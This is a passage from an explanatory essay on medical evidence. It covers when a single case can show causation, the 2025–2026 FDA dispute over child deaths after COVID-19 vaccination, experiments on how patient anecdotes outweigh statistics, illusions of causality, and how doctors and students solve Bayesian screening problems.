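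- The injury has a location or pattern that points to the treatment, such as an ulcer in the gullet where a tablet lodged.
- Physical or chemical tests can demonstrate the damage or malfunction directly.
- The patient has an infection that came from the product. For instance, genetic tests can identify the weakened virus of a live vaccine in the patient's tissue.

These cases can be judged without a background rate because the alternative explanations would almost never produce the same evidence, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is close to zero.

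Repetition can also make a single patient's case convincing. Suppose someone comes out in hives about once a year for no known reason. The chance that an attack begins in any given hour is about 1 in 8,760. If the attacks are unrelated to vaccination visits, the chance that hives would appear within an hour of each of two doses is about 1 in 77 million. Hives after both doses would therefore be strong evidence that something about the visits caused them, but the cause might be the nurse's latex gloves rather than the vaccine, and doctors can test for a latex allergy separately.

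Benefits can be equally obvious. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, discuss treatments with effects too large to be explained by bias. One is the "mother's kiss", used when a child has something stuck in one nostril. A parent closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth. Suppose a bead has been stuck for 24 hours and comes out within ten seconds of the parent blowing. The comparison is with the 8,640 earlier ten-second periods in which it stayed put. Glasziou and colleagues suggest that when the treated and untreated rates differ by a factor of more than about ten, and chance is an unlikely explanation, confounding is unlikely to account for the difference.

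This argument applies only when the condition was stable or getting worse and the change follows treatment quickly. It doesn't apply to a cold, which will soon clear up anyway. The argument also covers only the effect that people observed. A treatment can work dramatically within minutes and still cause harm years later, and detecting that harm would take a larger study.

### The dispute over child deaths after COVID-19 vaccination

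A dispute that began in late 2025 involved all these problems. In September, according to Science-Based Medicine, news organisations reported that FDA officials planned to link 25 child deaths to COVID-19 vaccines. On 28 November, Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, told his staff that "at least 10 children have died after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. He proposed stricter rules for approving vaccines.

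Within days, twelve former FDA commissioners criticised Prasad for proposing sweeping changes without presenting evidence, and Senator Bill Cassidy asked for a briefing, according to CIDRAP's *Former FDA heads, Sen Cassidy push back on FDA official’s claim*. In a reply quoted in New India Abroad's *Twelve former US FDA commissioners express deep concern about agency's vaccine change*, the health department did not address the request for evidence but said that criticism from officials who had opposed raising standards "confirms we are on the right track".

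The staff review became public in May 2026. FDA medical officers had examined 96 reported deaths of children under 18, using categories from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which studies drug safety:

| Category | Main requirement | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, and no other explanation | 0 |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, and another explanation is unlikely | 2 |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could explain it | 5 |
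| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible | 62 |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information | 27 |

Prasad's figure of ten came from the staff, who reported in an email of 22 November that ten deaths were "probably or possibly" related to vaccination (Høeg, 2026, *New Information Disclosed*). Prasad wrongly changed this to "because of". If another cause explains a "possible" death equally well, the death doesn't belong in a count of children whom the vaccine killed. "At least" was also unjustified, since the true number could be lower or higher than ten.

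By 5 December, the staff had reclassified three of the ten cases as unlikely or unassessable. Høeg, who had presented some of the cases inside the FDA and later ran its drug centre, asks whether they were pressured to do so. She questions the removal of the case of a 15-year-old boy who drowned six days after vaccination and had myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Her questions are fair, and the published drafts do not settle them. A heading in the review's appendix still mentions eight possible cases, which suggests late revision but not the reason for it. The staff warned that experts can disagree about how to classify the same case.

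Reports of the review went too far in the other direction. KFF Health News' *No Child Deaths Conclusively Linked To Covid Vaccine, FDA Says* (2026) and BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* emphasized in their headlines that no death was rated "certain". But that rating requires, among other things, a plausible response when the patient stops the drug and, if necessary, a satisfactory result when the patient takes it again. Neither is possible when a child has died after an injection, so we learn very little from a finding of zero. BioSpace also reports seven deaths possibly linked to vaccination and two probably linked, but the seven include the two.

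The newsletter Inside Medicine estimates that the vaccine probably caused between two and five of the deaths, though the real number could be zero. If, for illustration, each death classed as possible had a 50% chance of being due to the vaccine and each classed as probable had an 80% chance, the expected number would be about four. If the cases were also independent, the chance that the vaccine caused none of them would be about 1 in 800. The review cautions that its categories don't translate into probabilities, so this example shows only that the lack of a certain case doesn't mean the vaccine probably caused no deaths.

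Inside Medicine also mentions more than 138 million doses, which matches the review's count of doses distributed for children under 12. That is the wrong denominator for six of the seven children, who were aged 13 to 16. The review says its data cannot give any rate.

### Was it the vaccine or a coincidence?

Four of the seven children had fallen ill within three days of vaccination. The review cites estimates that between 0.3 and 3.6 in every 100,000 people under 35 die suddenly of heart problems each year. If 10 million adolescents each had two doses, we would expect between 1 and 14 such deaths within a week of a dose by coincidence, so the number of deaths alone doesn't show that the vaccine killed anyone.

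However, the reviewers had autopsy reports for all seven children as well as a count, and five of the deaths involved myocarditis, which the vaccines were already known to cause. Høeg's best argument is that unusual damage can identify the cause in a single case, as the cancer mesothelioma points to asbestos. She cites the pathologist James Gill, whose team described two boys who died three and four days after a second dose. The boys' hearts did not look like those of patients with typical myocarditis.

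This would be the kind of evidence Aronson and Hauben had in mind if the pattern hardly ever occurred without vaccination, but two cases cannot establish that. The damage resembled the effect of a surge of stress hormones, and in one of the seven cases the FDA's cardiologist thought such damage resulted from the cardiac arrest.

The CDC had found parvovirus, a common virus that can inflame the heart, in one of the boys Gill examined. Gill replied that about half of people carry it in their tissues. He was right to cite this base rate, because if a test nearly always finds the virus when it is the cause of death, and finds it half the time otherwise, a positive result favours the virus as the cause by only about 2 to 1. Høeg suspects that fewer children than adults carry it. If one child in five carried it, the ratio would be about 5 to 1.

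Population studies show that any deaths must be rare, but they do not rule them out. In CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, the physician Jake Scott cites a study of 333 young Americans with myocarditis after vaccination, none of whom died of heart problems. If 1 in 500 such patients died, there would still be about an even chance of no deaths among 333. The study also followed hospital patients, so it would have missed a child who died in bed before anyone suspected an illness, as two of the seven did. South Korean surveillance found no deaths from myocarditis among 3.7 million vaccinated adolescents. If it would have caught such deaths, a risk above about 1 in 1.2 million is unlikely, but a risk of that size could still mean eight deaths among 10 million adolescents. Scott rejects Prasad's conclusions but accepts that fatal cases are "rare but real".

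Other defenders made claims that a single case could refute. PolitiFact quotes a statement that "no deaths" had been observed. This may be true of the patients researchers followed up, but readers could easily take it to cover every vaccinated child. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *FDA Makes Unjustified Claims about COVID Vaccine Deaths* states that FDA staff had earlier concluded that the vaccine did not cause the deaths. According to the review, staff had examined the reports before but did not normally decide the cause of individual cases.

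The staff recommended adding "myocarditis with fatal outcomes" to the labels of all mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, the type made by Pfizer and Moderna. In a June letter, Johnson (2026) asked what had become of this recommendation and mentioned another internal memo that identified three possible deaths among people aged 18 to 24. In October, the highly critical article *COVID coverup* (Thacker, 2026) reported that the FDA had still not acted. According to *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (Raflik, 2026), Johnson released a further memo on 20 November and requested more records. A warning that deaths can happen needs much less evidence than a claim about how many there were, so the recommendation was reasonable even if the vaccine caused only one of the seven deaths.

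A parent also needs to know the risks of leaving a child unvaccinated, which registers of side effects can't show. McCrear (2026), in *Unvaccinated COVID-19 Infection Tied to Higher Myocarditis Risk*, describes a study of 4 million people in which unvaccinated children and young adults who caught COVID-19 had higher risks of myocarditis and death than those who had the Pfizer vaccine and were not infected. This is evidence that infection is more dangerous than the vaccine. But a parent can only choose whether to vaccinate a child, not whether the child catches COVID-19. The fairest comparison would therefore be between all vaccinated and all unvaccinated people, infected or not.

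## Experiments that set one story against a statistic

Hearing about one patient from a trial shouldn't change the mind of anyone who already knows the trial's results, because the results include that patient. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does change people's minds. They made up a clinical trial of vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches, a treatment that sounds plausible but that few people have strong views about.

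### A patient the trial had already counted

Experiment 1a had four groups, with 431 online participants in total after Line and colleagues had removed anyone who failed an attention check:

- The first group read that the injections were 87.3% effective in a trial with 1,000 patients.
- The second read only a story about Jamie, a patient in a trial, who had fewer headaches after her injection.
- The third read the statistic and then the story of Jamie's success.
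- The fourth read the statistic and then a story in which the injection failed. Jamie still had headaches and was too tired and unfocused to play with her daughter. The story mentioned no side effects.

Everyone then rated how effective the injections were, how likely they would be to try them, and how likely they would be to give them to their child.

The first three groups gave similar ratings. The fourth group thought the injections much less effective and was less willing to use them. Jamie's success alone was about as persuasive as the results for 1,000 patients. Line and colleagues point out that the readers who saw only her story knew she was in a clinical trial, so they could reasonably have supposed that other patients did well too.

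Perhaps the story of failure just reminded people that the treatment sometimes fails, which "87.3% effective" doesn't state explicitly. In experiment 1b, also with 431 participants, the statistics-only group therefore read that the injections had worked for 87.3% of patients and failed for 12.7%. People who also read about Jamie's failure still gave lower ratings. Another group read one story of success and one of failure, which Line and colleagues hoped would make them rely more on the statistic, but it didn't reliably do so. The pair was balanced but not representative, because it suggested a success rate of 50%. To match the trial, participants would have needed about seven stories of success for every story of failure.

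Experiment 1c was much larger, with 1,539 participants, and repeated the comparison between the statistic alone and the statistic with the story of failure. The table shows how the story affected each rating, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Experiment | Effective? | Would try it? | Would give it to a child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −1.71 (−2.26 to −1.17) | −0.70 (−1.36 to −0.05) | −0.87 (−1.55 to −0.20) |
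| 1b | −1.33 (−1.86 to −0.77) | −0.43 (−1.22 to 0.33) | −0.91 (−1.72 to −0.17) |
| 1c | −1.49 (−1.83 to −1.15) | −1.23 (−1.77 to −0.71) | −0.87 (−1.31 to −0.44) |

These numbers come from a statistical model of the ratings. Assuming the software's default settings, they are changes in the logarithm of the odds of giving a higher rating, not points on the rating scale. An effect of −1.71 is large for a few sentences about a patient already included in the figures. If half the people who saw only the statistic rated the injections 4 or 5 out of 5, this effect would mean that only about 15% of those who also read about Jamie did so.

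The effect on willingness to try the injections was less consistent, and in experiment 1b it could have been due to chance. Line and colleagues had wondered whether parents would be more cautious on behalf of their children, but the story didn't clearly affect the rating about children more than the others.

### Why a success did not raise ratings

Line and colleagues had expected the story of success to make the statistic more persuasive. It didn't, and they suggest this is because people generally give unfavourable information more weight than favourable information.

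Expectations may also explain why the two stories had unequal effects. Someone who has just read that a treatment works for 87.3% of patients expects it to work for Jamie, so if they wrongly count her as an extra patient, a failure will change their estimate more than a success would. But this doesn't explain why the failure had such a large effect, since one more patient hardly matters beside 1,000.

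Ratings were probably not already too high for a success story to raise them, because an icon array did raise them in experiment 1c. Half the participants saw the array, a picture of 100 small figures, with blue for patients who would benefit and green for those who wouldn't. Its effect on ratings of effectiveness was +1.02.

Participants who saw both the picture and the story also saw a circle around one of the figures, to show that Jamie was one of the people in the trial. Line and colleagues thought this might weaken the story's effect, but their estimate of how much the picture changed that effect was 0.00. To see what this means, suppose again that half the people who saw only the statistic gave a rating of 4 or 5. The model then implies:

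| | No story | Story of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | 50% | 18% |
| Picture | 73% | 38% |

The story lowers the share by 32 points without the picture and by 35 points with it. The picture seems to have helped people appreciate how high 87.3% is, so the story's influence apparently didn't come from misjudging that number. Nor did it come only from thinking that Jamie was an extra patient, unless people ignored the circle. The picture still offset about two-thirds of the drop caused by the story. Given the margin of error, the picture could also have weakened the story's effect by up to a third, or strengthened it by as much.

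### Real treatments and real patients' accounts

In experiment 2, Line and colleagues studied three real choices: an epidural for pain in labour, a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, and the hormonal intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive. The 1,408 participants read material from decision aids, which are leaflets that help patients weigh up their options. Some first read a patient's account from an online forum or an existing decision aid. In the IUD material, participants read that 998 of every 1,000 women with the device will not become pregnant in the first year. One of the patients' accounts was by Jennifer, who had found the insertion "horrible", taken painkillers for two months, and given up on the device after seven months.

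The accounts lowered ratings again, but much less than in the first three experiments. The effect was −0.18 for effectiveness (−0.35 to 0.00) and −0.22 for willingness to try or recommend the treatment (−0.37 to −0.06). On the same assumption about the model, these effects would reduce the odds of a higher rating by about 16% and 20%, respectively.

It is also less clear that these readers made a mistake. Jennifer's account gave them a reason to hesitate before trying an IUD, because the leaflet listed possible side effects but she described what it was like to have them for months, which a reader may not have known. She did not say she had become pregnant, so her account was no reason to think the IUD was less effective as a contraceptive.

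The accounts clearly lowered both ratings among women and had little effect among men, although this difference could be due to chance. They also had less effect for the HPV test than for the two treatments. Line and colleagues suggest that people may be more favourable to tests than to treatments. A simpler possibility is that the HPV account was not very negative. Emily, the woman in it, was annoyed by her result, but a helpline reassured her, and she recognised that she wouldn't have known about the infection without the test.

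The icon arrays made little difference this time, perhaps because they were a small part of a long leaflet.

### Did participants assume the story must matter?

One objection to experiments like these is that participants may be following the ordinary rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect what speakers tell them to be relevant. If a researcher gives you a statistic and then tells you about Jamie, you may conclude that you are meant to use her story. You might not draw that conclusion from a neighbour's chance remark.

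Line and colleagues reply that participants would then have used the story of success too, but they didn't. In experiment 2, the researchers also presented the account before the leaflet, so that it was not the last thing people read before answering.

These replies help, but neither is conclusive. A trial patient picked at random would have had an 87.3% chance of being a success, so a participant who reads about a failure might suspect that someone chose it as a warning. A success needs no such explanation, so the assumption of relevance could also produce unequal effects. The accounts in experiment 2 also contained details about side effects that were in fact relevant.

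*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) tested the question more directly by telling people that the information was irrelevant. In the main experiment, 1,500 participants estimated the share of analysts who rated an invented company positively, with a chance of a $30 bonus for accuracy. They started from an estimate of 50% and saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's leaders. They then learned whether the recommendation was about this company or a different one. If it was about a different one, they should have returned to 50%, and they had to pass a test showing that they understood this.

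Estimates remained 1.3 points away from 50% on average after a recommendation without a story turned out to be irrelevant, and 4.2 points away when the irrelevant recommendation came with a story. The gap was about the same when participants knew beforehand that the information was irrelevant. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the glowing or damning descriptions with more neutral ones, the story no longer had a clear extra effect. They argue that a vivid description leads people to imagine a good or bad company, and that people can't fully undo this afterwards. About a third of the effect appeared among participants who said the story had not influenced them.

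So stories can affect people who know they should ignore them. But the effect was small, and the stories were analysts' opinions about companies, not patients' experiences. The much larger effect in the B-12 experiments may still be partly due to participants assuming the story was relevant. Researchers could test this by telling participants that a computer had picked Jamie at random from the 127 patients for whom the injections failed.

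### Stories that match the figures

A single story can mislead, but a set of stories might not if its mix of successes and failures matches the actual cure rate. Suppose one operation cures three-quarters of patients and another cures half. Three successes and one failure would represent the first operation fairly, and two of each would represent the second. Someone who heard two successes and two failures for both would get the impression that the operations were equally good.

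*Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions* (Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel, 2005) compared representative and unrepresentative stories about two treatments for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Participants, who included people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia, read the cure rates for bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty, a less invasive procedure, and stories from patients who had had each treatment.

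Fagerlin and colleagues gave people the same cure rates but different stories. When the cure rates were in ordinary sentences, 41% of those who read representative stories chose bypass surgery, compared with 20% of those who read unrepresentative stories. When the researchers added a picture of the cure rates and a quiz about them, the shares were 38% and 44% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

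In a second study, the quiz made no difference, but 40% of people who saw the picture chose bypass surgery, compared with 27% of those who didn't. Fagerlin and colleagues conclude that the picture reduced the influence of the stories. The picture could instead have made bypass surgery more attractive, as Line's picture did for the injections. But the first study is harder to explain this way, because the picture and quiz together raised the share choosing bypass surgery only among people who had read the unrepresentative stories.

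A picture weakened the stories here but not in the B-12 experiment, possibly because Fagerlin's participants were using the stories to compare two treatments. A picture that made the comparison easy would have given them less reason to rely on the stories. Line's participants were judging a single treatment, and its failure for Jamie may have made it less appealing without changing their idea of its success rate. The studies also differed in the number of stories, the illness and the kind of picture, so this explanation is only a guess.

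Chadwick, Goldwater and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Anecdotes of IVF Success on Treatment Decision Making*, examined whether stories might encourage people to continue a treatment that is unlikely to work. They asked 606 Australian women to imagine that six cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) had failed, and that their doctor put the chance of success with another cycle below 5%. Some women then read about a couple in the same position who tried again and had a baby. Others read about that couple and a second one, who had three more cycles without success. The rest read no story.

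| | No story | Success | Success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to have another cycle (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Average estimate of the chance of success | 37% | 39% | 42% |

The women who read both stories were more willing to continue than those who read none, although Chadwick and colleagues had expected the second couple's story to cancel out the effect of the first. As in experiment 1b, one success and one failure are not a representative sample. A sample that matched the doctor's figure would include at least 19 failures for each success.

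But these results are not strong evidence that the stories had an effect. Only 7% of the women who read no story had had IVF themselves, compared with 12% and 13% in the other groups, and women with experience of IVF were much keener to continue. When Chadwick and colleagues took this into account, the overall effect of the stories was no longer statistically significant.

Women who had read no story estimated the chance at 37% on average, even though they had just read that it was below 5%. Across the three groups, women who had had IVF estimated it at about 70%, perhaps because the treatment had worked for many of them. People can disregard a statistic even without hearing a story, and their own experience may influence them more than a stranger's.

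### When stories are more persuasive

Researchers have often disagreed about whether stories or statistics are more persuasive. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined the results of 61 papers and found that the answer depends on how emotionally involved people are. Stories were more influential when the threat was severe, the subject was health, or the decision affected the person making it, and statistics were more influential under the opposite conditions. Chadwick and colleagues, summarising the analysis, add that statistics were more persuasive overall.

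Arguments about vaccines usually meet the conditions under which stories persuade people more than statistics do. Martin might well trust a statistic about the reliability of washing machines over his uncle's experience with one, but not a statistic about a flu vaccine over his uncle's experience with it.

However, being persuaded by a story is not necessarily an error. An earlier manuscript by Freling and colleagues (2014) gives the example of advertising Gardasil, an HPV vaccine. The manufacturer could describe one woman who suffered after catching the virus, or say how many people will catch it in their lifetime. If the woman's story persuades more people to have the vaccine, that shows stories are effective, but not that those people reasoned badly. The B-12 experiments are better evidence of an error because the statistic already included the patient in the story.

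Stories don't always have much effect, even on health decisions. *Social Media Health Information Formats and Endometriosis Treatment-Seeking Intentions* reports a randomised trial in which a post with a personal story made people slightly more favourable (by 0.13 points) to laparoscopy, a type of keyhole surgery, than a post without one. The story had no clear effect on whether they intended to have the operation. Ecker and colleagues (2020) found that corrections of misinformation were no more effective when written as stories.

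Stories may also make people less critical of the evidence they accompany. *Narrative visualizations* cites an experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues in which readers of news about scientific studies were less likely to notice flawed conclusions when the descriptions included anecdotes.

### What people remember the next day

In most of these experiments, people answered within minutes of reading the statistic, but outside the laboratory they may have heard it weeks earlier. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) measured how the influence of stories and statistics changes over a day.

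Participants in one experiment were told about three imaginary products with positive and negative reviews, and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. All proportions of positive reviews were equally likely, so participants should have started at 50%. For one product they received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another they received a story, which was one randomly chosen review with a description of the customer's experience. In one story, Justin went to a restaurant where the fish looked stale and the waiter was rude. For the third product they received neither. Participants gave their estimates immediately and again a day later. The final sample had 985 people.

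| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Change in estimate immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Change remaining after a day | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Correctly recalled what kind of information they had and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

The journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that the effect of statistics faded by 73% and the effect of stories by 32%. Only 7% of participants could recall the exact statistic the next day, while 45% mentioned details from the story without being asked.

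At first, participants gave both the stories and the statistics sensible weight. A single randomly chosen review is quite informative to someone who knows nothing else about a product, and Graeber and colleagues calculate that it should have changed estimates by about 19 points, compared with 22 for the statistics. The stories had the greater influence only later, as participants forgot the statistics.

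Graeber and colleagues think that people forget statistics because they are hard to tell apart. "4 of 13" for a restaurant is easy to mix up with "9 of 15" for a bicycle, but a story about stale sushi is harder to confuse with other information. Several further experiments support this explanation. The advantage of stories grew when participants had to keep track of six products instead of three. Stories lost their influence faster when they resembled one another. When participants imagined a typical review as they read a statistic, the statistic influenced them for longer, although no more strongly at first. Among people who remembered what kind of information they had received and whether it was positive, stories and statistics kept their influence about equally well.

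Leila's trial result might have the same problem. By the next dinner, Martin may have heard that one vaccine is 60% effective, another is 95% effective, and half the patients in some hospital were vaccinated, but he has only one story about an uncle who spent a week in bed. In a summary of the research published by RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, Graeber and colleagues advise giving people statistics shortly before they decide, and adding stories that are consistent with the figures. But their experiments were about unfamiliar products and lasted one day. People may remember a statistic better if it concerns their own illness or if they hear it repeatedly.

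### Giving a useless treatment the credit

The story of a person's own recovery can also mislead, even though nobody chose it for effect. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes a standard experiment that psychologists use to study this. Participants see a series of records for patients with an invented disease. Each record shows whether the patient took a certain drug and whether they recovered. Participants then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. In the records, patients recover equally often with and without the drug, so the correct rating is 0.

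*When Success Is Not Enough* gives the usual measure of how strongly a treatment and an outcome are connected:

ΔP = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug)

This is the difference between the two rows of the two-by-two table, and here it is zero. Even so, many participants conclude that the drug works, a mistake that psychologists call an illusion of causality. In *Illusions of causality*, a review of this research, Matute, Blanco and colleagues explain that the illusion is strongest when most patients recover and most of them take the drug. With 100 patients and a useless drug, the number who take it and recover varies greatly:

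| Recovery rate with or without the drug | Patients who take it | Patients who take it and recover |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 | 60 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 |
| 20% | 75 | 15 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 |

In the first row, participants see 60 apparent successes. The evidence that the drug is useless comes from the 25 patients who didn't take it, 20 of whom also recovered. Someone who takes a remedy every time they feel ill never sees what happens without it. The review points out that people can control how often they take a remedy, though not how often an illness clears up by itself. If they sometimes went without the remedy, they could compare how often they recovered with and without it.

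Knowing in advance that most people recover also helps. In the first experiment of *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, some participants learned to expect frequent recovery before they saw any patients take the drug, and this reduced or prevented the illusion. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* tested whether teaching people to consider the base rate would help and, as its title indicates, the teaching gave some protection.

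Redelmeier and Shafir (2024), in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, found that a single patient's improvement can be enough. They described someone who had started a doubtful treatment, and asked whether that person should continue. In one version the patient felt better soon afterwards, and in the other nothing had changed. Each of their 1,497 community participants saw only one version of one case. The researchers also sent someone to ask 100 pharmacists about a vitamin B-12 supplement for tiredness. The table shows the share who recommended continuing in some of the cases:

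| Treatment | Patient felt better | No change |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's leftover antibiotics for a sore throat | 45% | 17% |
| Sugar powder for insomnia | 83% | 17% |
| Copper bracelet for wrist pain | 78% | 25% |
| Horse shampoo for baldness | 65% | 7% |
| Vitamin B-12 for tiredness, despite normal levels | 80% | 33% |
| Vitamin B-12 for tiredness (pharmacists) | 82% | 63% |

Some of these recommendations are defensible. A copper bracelet is cheap and harmless, so a patient who feels better might as well keep wearing it, even if the chance that it helped is small. Redelmeier and Shafir accept that continuing a harmless treatment can be reasonable, but note that misusing antibiotics does real harm. A sore throat often clears up by itself, so feeling better the next day is very weak evidence that the antibiotics worked. New hair would be stronger evidence, but in the case as written, the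 man's hair only "seems better", and researchers agree that horse shampoo doesn't work.

Sievert, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery attributions and future expectations for antibiotics after precautionary prescribing*, asked British participants to imagine having an ear infection, taking antibiotics that a doctor had offered as a precaution, and recovering within a few days. Participants then rated what they thought had cured them, on a scale from 0 (entirely their immune system) to 100 (entirely the antibiotics).

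In the first study, with 252 people, the doctor told some participants that 85% of such infections clear up by themselves. They gave the antibiotics about as much credit as people who had heard no figure. In the second study, with 2,448 people, the doctor said more plainly that antibiotics would be ineffective for such infections. This lowered the average rating to 61, compared with 73 without the information. That is still high, because if 85% of patients would have recovered anyway, antibiotics can have made the difference between recovering and not recovering for at most 15%.

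Most participants (84.5%) correctly answered a question about the figure, and leaving out the others didn't change the result. Some participants may have thought that the antibiotics sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. The conversational objection applies here too, because when a doctor says that a drug probably won't help and then offers it, a patient could reasonably suppose that the doctor expects it to do some good.

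## Experiments on how people calculate with medical numbers

Most of the people who credited antibiotics with curing an imagined ear infection knew the base rate but gave it little weight. Psychologists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1970s, usually by giving people all the figures they need and comparing their answers with the results of Bayes' rule.

### Base rates in plain sight

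In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky described a student called Tom W. as intelligent, tidy and fond of corny puns, with little sympathy for other people. They asked 114 psychology graduate students to rank nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each. More than 95% thought computer science more likely than humanities or education, although another group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The rankings almost exactly matched those of a third group, who had judged how much Tom resembled the typical student in each field.

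A good enough description could outweigh odds of 3 to 1, but the psychology students had little faith in this one, which supposedly came from personality tests Tom took at school. They guessed that such tests would predict the right field only 23% of the time.

In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told 86 others that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer.

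We can work out how far apart the two groups should have been without knowing how informative the descriptions were. The odds that a man is an engineer are the odds in the whole set of descriptions multiplied by the likelihood ratio for his description. That ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when we compare them:

(70/30) / (30/70) = 5.4

The odds should have been 5.4 times as high in the group with more engineers. If the group with fewer engineers said 50%, the other should have said 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively.

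When people had no description, they correctly used the base rate and answered 30% or 70%. Kahneman and Tversky designed one description to be useless. It said that Dick was 30, married, able and popular with his colleagues, which fits a lawyer as well as an engineer. The median answer after reading it was 50% in both groups, so a few irrelevant details were enough to make people ignore the base rate.

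The participants had some excuse for relying on the descriptions. They had read in the instructions that a panel of experts had been highly accurate at the same task, which implies that the descriptions were informative. As with the story of Jamie's headaches, they may also have assumed that a researcher would describe Dick only if they were meant to use the description.

### The mammogram problem

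Doctors face a similar problem when they interpret a test. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians use mammograms, X-rays that can reveal breast cancer, and concluded that many of them make major errors. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, adapted his problem as follows:

- A woman of 40 who attends routine screening has a 1% chance of having breast cancer.
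- If she has it, there is an 80% chance that her mammogram will be positive.
- If she doesn't have it, there is a 9.6% chance that her mammogram will be positive anyway.

Her mammogram is positive. To find the chance that she has cancer, we divide the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078, or 7.8%

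According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 95 out of 100 physicians in Eddy's report put the chance of cancer after a positive test between 70% and 80%, about ten times too high. A positive result does raise a woman's chance of cancer from 1% to nearly 8%, but a doctor who tells her she probably has cancer is badly misinforming her.

An answer of 80% suggests a reversed conditional, but other mistakes also lead to answers in this range. To find out how people reach their answers, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage asked 60 students in Salzburg to solve 15 problems of this kind and write down their working. None of the students knew Bayes' rule. The table shows what they did when the problems gave probabilities like those above:

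| Method | Result for the mammogram problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 7.8% | 16% |
| Use the 80%, sometimes with a small adjustment | About 80% | 23% |
| Multiply 1% by 80% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Subtract 9.6% from 80% | 70% | 7% |
| Use the base rate alone | 1% | 1% |
| Other or unclear | | 44% |

Students who multiplied 1% by 80% used the base rate but left out the healthy women who test positive. They therefore calculated the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive. So "base-rate neglect" describes only some of the mistakes people make with such problems.

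Experienced doctors can disagree widely about the same figures. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 24 physicians about a test for hidden blood in the stool, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. The doctors knew that 0.3% of people screened have the cancer, that the test detects half of those cases, and that 3% of people without the cancer also test positive. Their estimates of the chance of cancer after a positive test ranged from 1% to 99%, while the correct answer is about 5%. More recently, AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reported similar problems among 553 physicians, nurses and physician assistants from clinics in eight American states.

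### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that earlier researchers had made the task unnecessarily hard by using percentages. They also gave students the problems in natural frequencies, which state probabilities as counts of people:

- Of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer.
- Of those 10 women, 8 have a positive mammogram.
- Of the 990 women without breast cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram.

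So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer, which is 8/103, or 7.8% again. We don't need to remember that 1% of women have cancer, because the counts of 8 and 95 already reflect how many women have cancer and how many don't.

With natural frequencies, the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 46%, and the share of answers based on the reversed conditional fell from 23% to 12%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tried a shorter version that gave students the proportion of people who both had cancer and tested positive, so they did not have to calculate it. In this version, 28% of answers were correct with probabilities and 50% with natural frequencies.

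Some researchers suggest that natural frequencies help because human minds evolved to learn by counting events, long before percentages existed. A doctor who had never seen a statistic could remember that 8 of the 103 patients with a certain symptom had the disease. But natural frequencies also make the arithmetic easier, which alone might explain the improvement.

In a second experiment, with 15 students in Konstanz, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that they did no better with percentages of a group, such as "80% of women with breast cancer have a positive mammogram", than with single-case probabilities. These percentages refer to groups of different sizes, so the students still had to use the base rate to combine them.

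Later studies have confirmed that natural frequencies help, but the typical success rate is lower than in earlier studies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) in which 24% of people solved Bayesian problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. This is a sixfold improvement, but about three-quarters of people still got the wrong answer.

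The Salzburg students may have done better partly because they had plenty of time. They spent an average of more than an hour on the first session. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also accepted answers such as "8/103" and ignored mistakes in the final division.

Natural frequencies also help people with medical training, but in two studies more than half of the participants still answered incorrectly when using them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that 46% of physicians answered correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 10% with probabilities. The figures for medical students in Binder and colleagues (2021) were 42% and 6%.

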